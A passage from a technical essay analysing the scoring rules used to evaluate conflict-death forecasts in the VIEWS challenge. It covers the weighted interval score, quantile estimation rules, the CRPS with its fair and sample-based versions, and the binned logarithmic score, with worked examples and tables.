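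For a median $m$ and $K$ intervals with levels $a_1$ to $a_K$, the weighted interval score is

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k}{2}\,IS_{a_k}\right).$$

Half the absolute error is the quantile loss at level 0.5, and $a_k/2$ times an interval score is the sum of two quantile losses. The bracket therefore contains $2K+1$ quantile losses, one for each reported quantile, and

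$$WIS = \frac{2}{2K+1}\sum_{i=1}^{2K+1} QL_{t_i}(q_i,y),$$

where $q_i$ is the forecast quantile at level $t_i$. This is twice the average quantile loss. The CRPS is twice the average over all levels between 0 and 1, so the weighted interval score approaches it as evaluators add evenly spaced levels. On forecasts from 26 influenza models, Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the CRPS and the version with 23 quantiles.

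Like the CRPS, the weighted interval score favours forecasts that are close to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a sharper one with a mean of 80 when the outcome is 190. The second forecast has the better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9, but the first has the better log score because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability. If these were forecasts of hospital beds needed, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with the second forecast and 118 with the first.

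The score is still widely used. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasts from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard in epidemiology, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11 intervals as the Forecast Hub.

### Events beyond the outermost level

Influenza activity and COVID-19 deaths are rarely zero for long in a large region, so a set of quantiles up to 0.99 describes most of what can happen. In conflict data, the quantiles at those same levels can all be zero, because the quantile at level $t$ is zero whenever the chance of any death is $1-t$ or less. If a forecaster's highest level is 0.95, a 4% chance of a massacre has no effect on her score, whether the massacre would kill 100 people or 100,000.

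This is why the truthful and always-zero forecasts have the same 90% interval in the running example. Both score 0 in quiet months and 200,000 when 10,000 people die, so the interval score cannot distinguish them, however much data we collect.

Adding levels in the middle does not help. With the 23 levels of the Forecast Hub, or with 99 evenly spaced levels from 0.01 to 0.99, both forecasters report zero at every level and have an expected weighted interval score of 100. With 999 levels from 0.001 to 0.999, the truthful forecaster's expected score improves only to 99.1, close to her expected CRPS of 99.

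Places that are already violent have the same problem further up the distribution. If a place has a 20% chance of any deaths in a given month, its overall 95% quantile is the 75% quantile of the toll in months with deaths, since a quarter of 20% is 5%. The interval score therefore depends on the toll in a moderately bad month, and the tolls in the worst quarter of violent months don't affect the interval.

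The tie also occurs in real data. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for its grid-cell models and the VIEWS benchmarks in each year from 2018 to 2023. In all six years, the always-zero forecast and the benchmark that draws at random from 20 years of records have mean interval scores that are identical to four decimal places. At most 1.9% of the second benchmark's draws for any cell are above zero, so all its 90% intervals are 0 to 0. At country level, where 13% of months have deaths, the corresponding benchmark has intervals that extend above zero, and it scores 1,101, slightly better than the always-zero forecast's 1,137.

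The interval score is still informative about cells where fighting is under way. In 2018 the main model of Mittermaier and colleagues had a mean interval score 25% lower than the always-zero forecast. The score fails on outbreaks in quiet places, which are probably what users most want to be warned about. For one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the model's draws were zeros, and then a significant number of people died. The two forecasts get the same interval score for that cell, even though the model assigned the violence a small probability and the always-zero forecast assigned it none.

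### Why VIEWS chose 90%

A wider interval would reduce the problem. Hegre and colleagues considered one but decided against it after simulations of overdispersed distributions, which have more variance than a Poisson. With 1,000 samples, estimates of quantiles outside the 90% interval quickly became less accurate.

A rough calculation shows how quickly. If a distribution has tail exponent $a$, the relative error of a quantile estimated from $n$ random draws is about

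$$\frac{1}{a}\sqrt{\frac{t}{(1-t)\,n}}.$$

The table applies this to an exponent of 1.5, the typical value for single attacks. The approximation is crude in the last row, where it relies on a single draw.

| Level | Draws above it, out of 1,000 | Relative error of the quantile | Draws needed for the accuracy of the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 9% | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 21% | 5,200 |
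| 0.995 | 5 | 30% | 10,500 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 67% | 53,000 |

If the monthly exponent is 0.5 instead, the errors are three times as large. A 99% interval, which needs the 0.995 quantile, would then depend heavily on which values happen to be drawn.

This is a reason to be cautious about samples, but higher quantile levels can still be used. Drauz and Becker, one of the teams in the challenge, submitted evenly spaced quantiles instead of random draws, which removes the randomness. In the running example, 1,000 evenly spaced quantiles always contain exactly 990 zeros and ten values of 10,000. The organisers could also have asked for one or two extreme quantiles separately. Bracher and colleagues warn that forecasters may not be comfortable issuing these, and a team that is very unsure of its 99.9% quantile might well prefer not to be scored on it.

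### Estimating quantiles from a small sample

Software packages offer several rules for estimating a quantile from a sample. They sort the draws, compute the quantile's position and interpolate if it falls between two draws. VIEWS uses the linear rule, the default in the Python library NumPy. This rule places the $t$-quantile of $n$ draws at position $1+t(n-1)$.

In their preprint, Hegre and colleagues illustrate the rule with the draws 0, 0, 4 and 10 and give 8.2 as the upper limit of the 90% interval, but 8.2 is the 90% quantile. The upper limit should be the 95% quantile, which is at position 3.85 and equals 9.1.

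When a sample has many zeros and one large value, the choice of rule can matter more than the forecast. The table shows the estimated 95% quantile for three samples that each contain one draw of 1,000 and differ only in the number of zeros.

| Rule | Position | 18 zeros | 19 zeros | 20 zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step (no interpolation) | $0.95n$, rounded up | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear (VIEWS) | $1+0.95(n-1)$ | 100 | 50 | 0 |
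| Median-unbiased | $0.95(n+\frac{1}{3})+\frac{1}{3}$ | 700 | 650 | 600 |
| Weibull | $0.95(n+1)$ | 1,000 | 950 | 900 |

With 19 zeros, exactly 95% of the draws are zero, so any number from 0 to 1,000 is a correct 95% quantile and none of the rules is wrong. But if 1,000 people die, the interval score is 19,050 under the linear rule and 1,950 under the Weibull rule. With 18 zeros, the only correct quantile is 1,000, but the linear rule gives 100. With 20 zeros, the only correct quantile is 0, but the Weibull rule gives 900. Only the step rule returns a correct quantile in all three cases, which makes it the safer choice for counts. Interpolation fills the gap between 0 and 1,000 with values to which the forecaster gave no probability, so it is better suited to continuous quantities.

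Large samples mostly remove the difference between the four rules at level 0.95. With 1,000 draws, each either 0 or 1,000, the rules disagree only if exactly 950 draws are zero. At level 0.999 they still disagree, because the linear rule returns almost exactly the second-largest draw and the Weibull rule the largest. With a tail exponent of 1.5, the largest draw is typically about 60% larger than the second-largest.

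Some forecasts in the challenge are small samples, such as the benchmark based on a country's last 12 months. If one of those months had 100 deaths and the others had none, linear interpolation between the sorted values gives an upper limit of 45, but the correct 95% quantile of the 12 values is 100.

### Conflict models and quantile loss

Forecasters also use quantile loss to train models. In quantile regression, they fit a model's parameters to minimise the loss at one or more quantile levels. The preprint lists one quantile regression entry, from the Center for Crisis Early Warning in Munich. It uses temporal fusion transformers, which are neural networks that combine past values of a time series with other inputs and forecast all the months ahead at once.

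A model trained only at moderate quantile levels has the same problem. At level 0.95, predicting zero minimizes the expected loss for a place with a 1% risk, as it does for a place with no risk. Distinguishing between the two therefore would not reduce the expected loss of a network trained only up to that level.

Quantile regression forests estimate quantiles without minimising quantile loss. Each tree sorts past cases into groups with similar features. For a new case, the forest weights past cases by how often they share its group, then takes every quantile from the weighted distribution of their outcomes. The ConflictForecast team used this method for grid cells. Mittermaier and colleagues included it as one of three methods in their automated selection procedure, which selected it only occasionally. For 75% of their global models, the procedure selected NGBoost, which they trained on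 the CRPS.

### Which higher levels to add

The running example shows how much a conflict evaluation could gain from quantile levels above 0.99. The table gives both forecasters' expected quantile loss, using the smallest correct quantile for the truthful forecaster.

| Level | Truthful report | Truthful forecaster's loss | Always-zero forecast's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
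| 0.995 | 10,000 | 49.5 | 99.5 |
| 0.999 | 10,000 | 9.9 | 99.9 |

At level 0.999 the truthful forecaster's expected loss is a tenth of the other's. Most of this difference would disappear if evaluators added the level to a long list. With the Forecast Hub's 23 levels plus 0.001 and 0.999, the truthful forecaster's weighted interval score is 92.8, compared with 100 for the other. Evaluators should therefore report the high levels separately or give them more weight, which is legitimate because the score is proper for any non-negative weights. The M5 competition on retail sales provides some precedent for using more extreme levels than VIEWS does, since it used intervals up to 99%, whose upper limit is the 0.995 quantile.

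Finding enough data is difficult because few outcomes exceed high quantiles. At most a share $1-t$ of outcomes exceed a correct $t$-quantile. About 190 countries provide some 2,300 country-months a year, so at most 23 outcomes a year would exceed correct 0.99 quantiles and about two would exceed correct 0.999 quantiles. The VIEWS grid has 157,320 cell-months a year, so the corresponding limits are 1,573 and 157. The actual numbers would be lower because many places are so safe that even these quantiles are zero. Mittermaier and colleagues count only between 1,277 and 1,683 cell-months with any deaths in a year.

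These outcomes are not independent, since one offensive can push deaths above the forecasts in several neighbouring cells for several months in a row. A level of 0.99 therefore looks feasible for countries over the six test years, while 0.999 looks feasible only for grid cells, and even then the result could depend on a handful of wars. Forecasters face a similar shortage of data when they build their models, so they have to pool many cells to estimate a 0.999 quantile. One cell's record from 1990 to April 2024 has 412 months, and deaths would exceed a correct 0.999 quantile in at most 0.4 of those months on average.

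Large tolls also make the average loss erratic, because the penalty grows in proportion to the number of deaths above the forecast. Gneiting describes a family of alternatives that apply an increasing function to both the forecast and the outcome before computing the loss. If that function is log(deaths + 1), the same quantile still minimizes the expected loss, but a single month with an extreme toll has much less influence on the average.

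## The continuous ranked probability score

VIEWS ranks the teams mainly by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Unlike the 90% interval score, the CRPS is different for a forecast with a 1% risk of a massacre than for one with no risk, though the difference is small.

### Three equivalent formulas

Let $F(x)$ be the forecast probability of $x$ deaths or fewer, and let $y$ be the number of people who die. The usual definition is

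$$CRPS(F,y) = \int_0^\infty \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}(x \ge y)\big)^2\,dx,$$

where $\mathbf{1}(x \ge y)$ is 1 if $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. That step is the cumulative distribution of a perfect forecast, so the CRPS measures the squared gap between the actual forecast and a perfect one. For counts, $F$ changes only at whole numbers, and the integral is a sum over $x = 0, 1, 2$ and so on. Each term is the Brier score for the event "$x$ deaths or fewer".

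The second formula uses quantile loss, with $q_t$ for the forecast quantile at level $t$:

$$CRPS(F,y) = 2\int_0^1 QL_t(q_t,y)\,dt.$$

The third uses two independent random draws from the forecast, $X$ and $X'$:

$$CRPS(F,y) = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

The first term is the forecast's average distance from the outcome, and the second is half its spread. Without the second term, a forecaster would do best by putting all her probability on her median, as she would under absolute error. *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026) gives all three formulas.

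We can show that the first and third formulas agree by treating the distance between two numbers as the number of thresholds that separate them. A threshold $x$ separates two draws with probability $2F(x)(1-F(x))$, so half the spread is the integral of $F(1-F)$. A threshold below $y$ separates a draw from the outcome with probability $F$, and one at or above $y$ does so with probability $1-F$. Subtracting $F(1-F)$ from these probabilities leaves $F^2$ below the outcome and $(1-F)^2$ at or above it, which are the squared gaps in the first formula.

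If the forecast is a single number, its spread is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. The score is therefore measured in deaths, and evaluators can use it to compare single-number forecasts directly with distributions.

Hegre and colleagues illustrate the score with two forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. Forecast B gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. A's cumulative probability is 0.9 at every number from 0 to 100. If nobody dies, A's gap is 0.1 at each of these 101 numbers, and its score is $101 \times 0.1^2 = 1.01$. If 101 people die, the gap is 0.9 and the score is 81.81. B's gap is 0.5 at every number from 0 to 119 in both cases, so B scores 30 in both. The third formula gives the same results.

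| Forecast | Deaths | Average distance from outcome | Half the spread | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10.10 | 9.09 | 1.01 |
| A | 101 | 90.90 | 9.09 | 81.81 |
| B | 0 | 60.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 |
| B | 101 | 60.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 |

If the two outcomes are equally common, B has the better average score, 30 against 41.41. But B does better only if 101 people die in more than 36% of months, and in most places such months are much rarer.

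### Rare events

The always-zero forecast has a cumulative probability of 1 everywhere. If $y$ people die, the gap is 1 at each of the $y$ numbers from 0 to $y-1$, so the score is $y$. The forecast's average CRPS is therefore the average number of deaths.

The scores of other forecasts depend on the death toll almost as closely. Mittermaier and colleagues correlated yearly CRPS with yearly deaths over the six test years. The correlation was exactly 1 for the always-zero forecast, as it must be, and 0.99998 for their main model. A change in a model's score from one year to the next is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model has improved.

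Now suppose that $M$ people die with probability $q$ and otherwise nobody does. The truthful forecaster's cumulative probability is $1-q$ from 0 to $M-1$. She scores $q^2M$ in a quiet month and $(1-q)^2M$ in a deadly one, so her expected score is

$$(1-q)\,q^2M + q\,(1-q)^2M = q(1-q)M.$$

The always-zero forecast has an expected score of $qM$. The truthful forecaster's skill relative to it is

$$1 - \frac{q(1-q)M}{qM} = q.$$

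In the running example, with $q$ at 1% and $M$ at 10,000, perfect knowledge of the risk reduces the expected score by only 1%.

| Month | Truthful forecaster | Always-zero forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet (99%) | 1 | 0 |
| Deadly (1%) | 9,801 | 10,000 |
| Expected score | 99 | 100 |

The truthful forecaster loses a point in every quiet month and gains 199 in a deadly one. Over six years at one place, she comes out ahead only if at least one massacre occurs, and the probability of that is about 52%.

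If a forecaster reports a probability $p$ instead of the true $q$, her expected CRPS is $M\big(q(1-q) + (p-q)^2\big)$. With $q = 1\%$ and $M = 10{,}000$, a forecaster who doubles the risk to 2% scores 100, the same as one who reports zero, and one who triples it to 3% scores 103, which is worse. An agency that can take cheap precautions would probably prefer either exaggerated forecast to no warning.

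The skill is even lower if the size of the massacre is uncertain. The truthful forecaster's skill is always one minus the predictive distribution's Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If $g$ is the Gini coefficient of the toll in months with deaths, the skill is $q(1-g)$. For a pure power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, $g$ is 0.5, so the maximum skill at a 1% risk is 0.5%.

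When evaluators pool many places, the overall skill of truthful forecasts is the average of the local skills, weighted by expected deaths. Countries at war dominate this average because they have most of the deaths and their local skill can be much higher. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) makes the general point that the CRPS gives more weight to forecasts with greater uncertainty. The paper treats this as a defect for extreme rainfall, because wet and dry districts have each built for their own climate and need accuracy equally. The weighting is easier to defend in conflict forecasting, since it counts every death equally, but it is poorly suited to an early-warning system that aims to detect new conflicts.

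### Heavy tails

If the number of deaths has an infinite mean, every forecast has an infinite expected CRPS. When the outcome exceeds the forecast's median, the forecast's cumulative probability is at least one half at every number between the two. The outcome's cumulative probability is zero there, so the squared gap is at least one quarter. The score is therefore at least a quarter of the distance from the median to the outcome, and that distance has an infinite mean. This is why *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) describes the CRPS as strictly proper only for distributions with a finite mean.

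The difference between two forecasts can nevertheless have a finite expected value. Let $F$ be the true distribution and $G$ a forecast. At each threshold, the expected Brier score of $G$ is $F(1-F) + (G-F)^2$. The first part is the same for every forecast and cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[CRPS(G,Y) - CRPS(F,Y)\big] = \int_0^\infty \big(G(x)-F(x)\big)^2\,dx.$$

If the tail exponent is $a$, the part that cancels falls like $x^{-a}$, and the area under it is infinite when $a$ is 1 or less. The squared difference falls at least as fast as $x^{-2a}$ if the forecast's tail is no heavier than the true one, so the area under it is finite when $a$ is above 0.5. For whole wars, Clauset estimated an exponent of 0.53 and Cirillo and Taleb estimated 0.67, both above 0.5. For example, if the chance of more than $x$ deaths is $x^{-0.67}$ for $x$ of at least 1, the truthful forecast and the always-zero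 forecast both have infinite expected scores. The truthful one is still better by 3.9 on average.

Evaluators should therefore score both models on the same months and average the monthly differences between their scores. The result equals the difference between the two average scores, but its margin of error depends on how much the monthly differences vary, and they vary much less than the scores themselves.

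For two fixed forecasts with finite means, the difference is bounded however many people die. Expanding the squares gives

$$CRPS(G,y) - CRPS(F,y) = \int_0^\infty (G-F)\big(G+F-2\cdot\mathbf{1}(x \ge y)\big)\,dx.$$

The second bracket always lies between −2 and 2, so the difference cannot exceed twice the area between the two cumulative curves. That area is at most the sum of the two forecasts' means. In the running example the area is 100, so the bound is 200. The truthful forecaster's advantage is 199 if 10,000 people die, and it is still 199 if 50,000 die, when the scores are 49,801 and 50,000.

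The bound keeps one catastrophe from dominating the comparison, but it also means that the difference between the two forecasts' scores stops changing once the toll exceeds the highest value either forecast allowed for. Because the bound depends on the forecasts, a model that predicts enormous tolls can still score far worse than another. This happened to the benchmark that repeats the last observed month. For 2023 it used the counts of October 2022 and scored 678.96 per country-month, while the always-zero forecast scored 53.54. Forecasts that are too low cannot produce such a gap, so the benchmark must have predicted far too many deaths.

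The grid-cell results of Mittermaier and colleagues show how much steadier differences can be than levels.

| Year | Always-zero forecast | Main model | Difference | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1444 | 0.1300 | 0.0144 | 10.0% |
| 2019 | 0.1154 | 0.1010 | 0.0144 | 12.5% |
| 2020 | 0.1319 | 0.1180 | 0.0139 | 10.5% |
| 2021 | 0.9398 | 0.9246 | 0.0152 | 1.6% |
| 2022 | 1.1375 | 1.1274 | 0.0101 | 0.9% |
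| 2023 | 0.2236 | 0.2147 | 0.0089 | 4.0% |

Across the six years, the always-zero forecast's score varies by a factor of ten, while the difference between its score and the model's varies by a factor of less than two. The model's advantage in deaths was largest in 2021, even though its skill fell sharply that year. The skill fell because a few extreme months, which neither forecast predicted, inflated the always-zero score in the denominator.

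A finite expected difference can still be too small to notice. Suppose a forecaster in the running example moves a probability of one in 100,000 from 10,000 deaths to a million. This raises her mean forecast by 10%, but her expected CRPS rises by only 0.0001, from 99. Adding other metrics does not solve the problem in general. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proves that the limitation Waghmare and Ziegel describe, that a forecast with the wrong tail can score almost perfectly, also applies to sets of scores.

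### Scoring a sample of draws

VIEWS computes the CRPS from each team's submitted draws, giving every draw equal weight. With $m$ draws $x_1$ to $x_m$, the third formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

The double sum has a million terms for 1,000 draws, but Krüger and colleagues give an equivalent formula that uses the sorted draws and is much faster to compute.

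A sample is a noisy version of the distribution behind it, and the noise worsens the score. If the draws are independent, the share of draws at or below $x$ varies around $F(x)$ with variance $F(1-F)/m$, which adds the same amount to the expected squared gap. Adding this up over all thresholds gives the result that Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) proved in *On the effect of ensemble size*:

$$\text{expected CRPS with } m \text{ draws} = \text{expected CRPS of } F + \frac{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|}{2m}.$$

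The penalty is proportional to the forecast's spread, whatever the outcome, so it is zero for the always-zero forecast. With $m$ draws, it raises a truthful forecaster's expected score by a fraction $1/m$, which is 8.3% for 12 draws and 0.1% for 1,000.

| Independent draws | Truthful forecaster's expected CRPS | Always-zero forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 107.3 | 100 |
| 15 (VIEWS minimum) | 105.6 | 100 |
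| 108 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 1,000 (VIEWS maximum) | 99.1 | 100 |

A forecaster who knows that the risk of a massacre is exactly 1% but submits fewer than 99 draws does worse on average than one who ignores the risk. To do better, she needs more than $(1-q)/q$ draws for a risk of $q$, or about 1,000 draws for a risk of one in 1,000. This is because a small sample can only understate or overstate a small risk. Most samples of 12 draws contain no massacre. In those that do, its forecast probability is usually 8.3%, which adds a penalty of 69 points in a quiet month.

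The VIEWS benchmarks differ in sample size. The 12-month benchmark has 12 values, its grid-cell version with neighbouring cells has 108, and the 20-year benchmark has 1,000. Ferro and colleagues derive a conversion between sample sizes for perfectly reliable forecasts. By this conversion, the 12-month benchmark's average at country level would fall from 49.4 to 45.6 if it had 1,000 draws. The benchmark is certainly not perfectly reliable, because it misses new wars, and 12 consecutive months are not independent draws. The disadvantage from its small sample is probably smaller than the conversion implies, but it could still matter when a complex model beats this benchmark by a few points.

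Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calls a score fair if forecasters who must submit random draws get the best expected score by drawing from the true distribution. The ordinary sample CRPS fails this test and favours overconfidence. When the outcome follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best distribution to draw from has a standard deviation of 0.38 with two draws, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight. The fair version changes only one divisor:

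$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

For independent draws, the corrected score has the same expected value for every sample size from two upwards, so the truthful forecaster scores 99 on average with either 12 draws or 1,000. As a side effect, a sample of 11 zeros and one 10,000 gets a perfect score of 0 in a month with no deaths. Ferro explains that this leniency is necessary because penalizing one stray draw would encourage forecasters to leave out rare events. In his comparison of two seasonal rainfall forecasts, the correction lowered both scores by about 5% and did not change their order. Conflict forecasts are more vulnerable because the risks are much smaller.

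The correction is valid only for random draws. Suppose a forecaster always submits 11 zeros and one 10,000 in the running example. Her fair score is 0 in a quiet month and 8,333 in a deadly one, so her expected score is 83, better than the truthful forecaster's 99. With 1,000 draws, the possible gain from choosing values deliberately shrinks to about 0.1. Roberts (2026) also warns, in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, that the adjusted score is fair only when the draws are exchangeable (their order carries no information) and behave like samples from a common distribution.

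Drauz and Becker's evenly spaced quantiles are not random draws, so the ordinary CRPS is the right score for their entry. Ferro cites a proof by Bröcker that the best $m$ values to submit under the ordinary score are the quantiles at levels $(i-\frac{1}{2})/m$, for $i$ from 1 to $m$. A competition that lets teams choose their values should therefore keep the ordinary score and require large samples. If an evaluator knows that the draws are random and the models have different sample sizes, they should use the fair version.

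Evaluators can also do more with a model's output than give each draw equal weight. Krüger and colleagues compared four ways to turn simulations from a Bayesian model into a distribution:

- The mixture-of-parameters method averages the model's exact distributions over its simulated parameter values.
- The empirical method gives each simulated outcome equal weight, as VIEWS does.
- Kernel density estimation smooths the simulated outcomes into a curve.
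- The Gaussian method fits a bell curve to their mean and standard deviation.

In a simulation with a known, mildly heavy-tailed distribution, the mixture was by far the most accurate. Its typical error under the CRPS was smaller with 150 parameter draws than that of kernel smoothing with 20,000 outcomes. The empirical and smoothing methods performed about equally, and the Gaussian method never converged on the true distribution. Krüger and colleagues recommend the mixture where the formulas are available and the empirical method otherwise.

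Their test had no spike at zero, which makes the last two methods even less suitable for conflict deaths. A bell curve fitted to the running example would give a 46% chance of a negative death toll and score 237 in a quiet month, compared with 1 for the true distribution. The mixture looks promising for hurdle and negative binomial models because it computes the chance of zero from a formula instead of counting zeros among the draws. VIEWS accepts only samples, but a team could compute the mixture and submit evenly spaced quantiles from it.

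### Should distance from the outcome matter?

Forecast B in the VIEWS example scores 30 if nobody dies and also 30 if 60 people die, although it gave the first outcome a 50% chance and the second none. The scores can match because the CRPS depends on where a forecast places all its probability, not just on the probability it gave the actual outcome. Du (2021), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, objects to this and prefers the log score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, a property called locality. He argues that the log score has a direct meaning in terms of probability and information, while scores such as the CRPS offer no comparable guide for decisions. *Towards improving the framework for probabilistic forecast evaluation* makes a similar case after comparing both scores on forecasts of global temperature.

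A second objection is that the CRPS can penalize very different errors equally. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that it cannot separate forecasts whose cumulative probabilities have the same total squared error. For example, if the true risk of a massacre is 1%, forecasts of 0% and 2% get the same expected score. The log score separates them sharply, because the forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite penalty if the massacre happens.

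Du also points out that transforming the data can change how the CRPS ranks forecasts. If 100 people die, a forecast of 10 scores better than a forecast of 250 on the original scale, but worse on logged deaths. A smooth transformation never changes how the log score ranks forecasts.

The main reply is that forecasters deserve credit for near misses. If 50 people die, a forecaster who was certain of 40 scores 10, while one who gave equal chances to 50 and 150 scores 25. Under a log score on exact counts, the first forecaster gets an infinite penalty, although a relief agency that prepared for 40 deaths would have been nearly ready. The argument is stronger for conflict data because UCDP's best estimates are uncertain. A difference between 97 and 101 recorded deaths may come from how the deaths were coded rather than from the violence.

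The difference between forecast and actual deaths is a sensible measure of error within a war, but much less so near zero, where it fails to distinguish war from peace. A forecaster who is certain of no deaths when one person dies scores 1, the same as one who is certain of 1,000 deaths when 1,001 die, even though the first missed the start of a conflict and the second made a trivial error.

When the users are known, their needs seem to give some basis for choosing between locality and sensitivity to distance, though Krüger and colleagues call the choice "ultimately subjective". The CRPS also has a useful interpretation for decisions, contrary to Du's claim. Because it adds up Brier scores, it measures the losses of agencies that respond to every possible death toll, with equal weight on every ratio of the cost of precautions to the loss they prevent. In the running example, the truthful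 forecast changes the decisions only of agencies whose ratio is below 1%. Those agencies have 1% of the weight, so her advantage is small. An aid organisation with cheap precautions and large potential losses is in that 1%, so the CRPS greatly understates the warning's value to that organisation.

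## The logarithmic score and its binned version

The log score gives forecasters much more relative credit than the CRPS for a correct warning of a rare massacre. It depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If $f(y)$ is the forecast probability of exactly $y$ deaths, the score is

$$LogS(f,y) = -\log_2 f(y).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of one half scores 1, and one who gave it one in 1,000 scores about 10. Halving the probability adds one bit, whether it falls from 80% to 40% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. If one model's average score is one bit lower than another's, it gave the outcomes twice as much probability on geometric average. Du recommends including the log score in every evaluation, partly because it has this direct interpretation. Using natural logarithms instead multiplies all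 scores by 0.69 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Why a local score must be logarithmic

Suppose there are more than two possible outcomes, and the score for outcome $x$ depends only on $x$ and on its forecast probability $p_x$. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, state that such a score is proper if and only if

$$S = a(x) - \lambda \ln p_x, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

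The term $a(x)$ is the same for every forecaster, so it cancels when scores are compared, leaving only the logarithm. Dawid and colleagues credit the theorem to Bernardo (1979), while Hegre and colleagues cite a version by Winkler (1969).

We can derive the logarithmic form for smooth scores from the requirement that the score be proper. Let $q_x$ be the forecaster's belief and $s_x(p_x)$ her score if $x$ happens. She can improve her expected score by moving a little probability from one outcome to another unless $q_x s_x'(p_x)$ is the same for all outcomes. For a proper score, these products must be equal when $p_x = q_x$. With three or more outcomes, we can hold one probability fixed while varying the others, so the common value must be a constant, $-\lambda$. The slope of the score is then $-\lambda/p$, so the score is logarithmic. With only two outcomes, each probability determines the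 other, and the Brier score also meets the condition.

Other proper scoring rules exist if the score can also depend on the probabilities of neighbouring counts. Dawid and colleagues describe one that uses the ratios between the probabilities of successive counts. It would not help when the forecast is a set of samples, because if two neighbouring counts are both missing from the samples, their estimated probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined.

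### Infinite scores and smoothing

A sample gives zero probability to every number that is not among its draws. Suppose a forecaster's 1,000 draws include ten values between 9,000 and 11,000. If 10,000 people die and none of the ten values is exactly 10,000, her log score is infinite, although her warning was excellent. One such month makes her average over all countries and years infinite too. A few wars would probably give every team in the VIEWS challenge an infinite average, which would make the ranking meaningless.

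Kernel density estimation can avoid infinite scores by replacing each draw with a small bell curve and averaging the curves. Krüger and colleagues tested this with a common rule that sets the curves' width to about $1.06\,\sigma m^{-1/5}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $m$ draws. Under the log score, the results varied greatly between simulation runs, even with large samples. Averaging the model's exact distributions over only 50 parameter draws worked better than smoothing 20,000 simulated outcomes.

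Smoothing works much worse when most values are zero. In the running example, 990 zeros and ten values of 10,000 give bell curves with a standard deviation of 265 deaths. Half the probability at zero moves to negative death tolls, and the density at zero falls to 0.0015 per death. The truthful forecaster would score 9.4 bits in a quiet month instead of 0.01. If 20,000 people died, she would score about 1,040 bits, because a bell curve has almost no probability so far from its centre. The always-zero forecast has a standard deviation of zero, so the rule gives a width of zero and no usable density.

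### The VIEWS remedy

Hegre and colleagues instead count how many draws fall in the same range as the outcome. They compute the score in four steps:

1. They divide death tolls into 11 ranges. Zero has a range to itself, the next nine ranges end at 2, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 deaths, and the last covers every higher toll.
2. They resample each forecast to 1,000 draws if it has a different number.
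3. They add one artificial draw to each range, which makes 1,011 draws.
4. They take the logarithm of the share of draws in the range that contains the outcome.

If $n_b$ of the 1,000 draws fall in that range, the binned log score is

$$-\log_2\left(\frac{n_b+1}{1011}\right).$$

The ranges widen as tolls rise because, Hegre and colleagues argue, people judge similarity more coarsely for large numbers. The artificial draws keep the score between 0.014, for a forecast with all its draws in the right range, and 9.98, for a forecast with none in that range.

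Their published example is a forecast with equal chances of 0 and 120 deaths. If 101 people die, the outcome is in the same range as 120, and that range's share is 501/1,011. The article gives a score of 0.702 for this outcome and 6.92 for an outcome in an empty range. It uses natural logarithms for these scores but defines the log score with base 2, which would give 1.01 and 9.98. The challenge's results do use base 2. In 2023 the always-zero forecast scored 0.121 for grid cells, which is what base 2 gives for the 1,683 cell-months with deaths that Mittermaier and colleagues count.

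Resampling keeps the artificial draws from dominating a small sample. Without it, twelve zeros plus 11 artificial draws would score 0.82 instead of 0.014 in a month with no deaths, enough to move the 12-month benchmark from among the best grid-cell benchmarks to last place.

The method of resampling also affects the score. In their preprint, Hegre and colleagues give the example draws 0, 0, 0, 2, 11 and 4 and report a score of 2.46 if 10 people die. But none of the six draws lies between 6 and 10, so the score should be 9.98. They resampled with a Python function designed for signals such as sound. It fits a smooth wave through the draws in the order listed and takes 1,000 points from the wave. About 18% of the points fall between 6 and 10, because the wave passes through that range as it rises from 2 to 11 and again as it falls to 4. Listing the draws in another order could give a different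 score.

The problem is worse for a sample of 11 zeros and one 10,000. The wave oscillates around zero, so about half the points are positive, and a quiet month scores 1.0 instead of 0.14. According to the published article, this function is only for rare cases when the organisers cannot otherwise obtain 1,000 draws. Picking 1,000 values at random from the original draws would avoid the problem.

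### How the artificial draws change the best report

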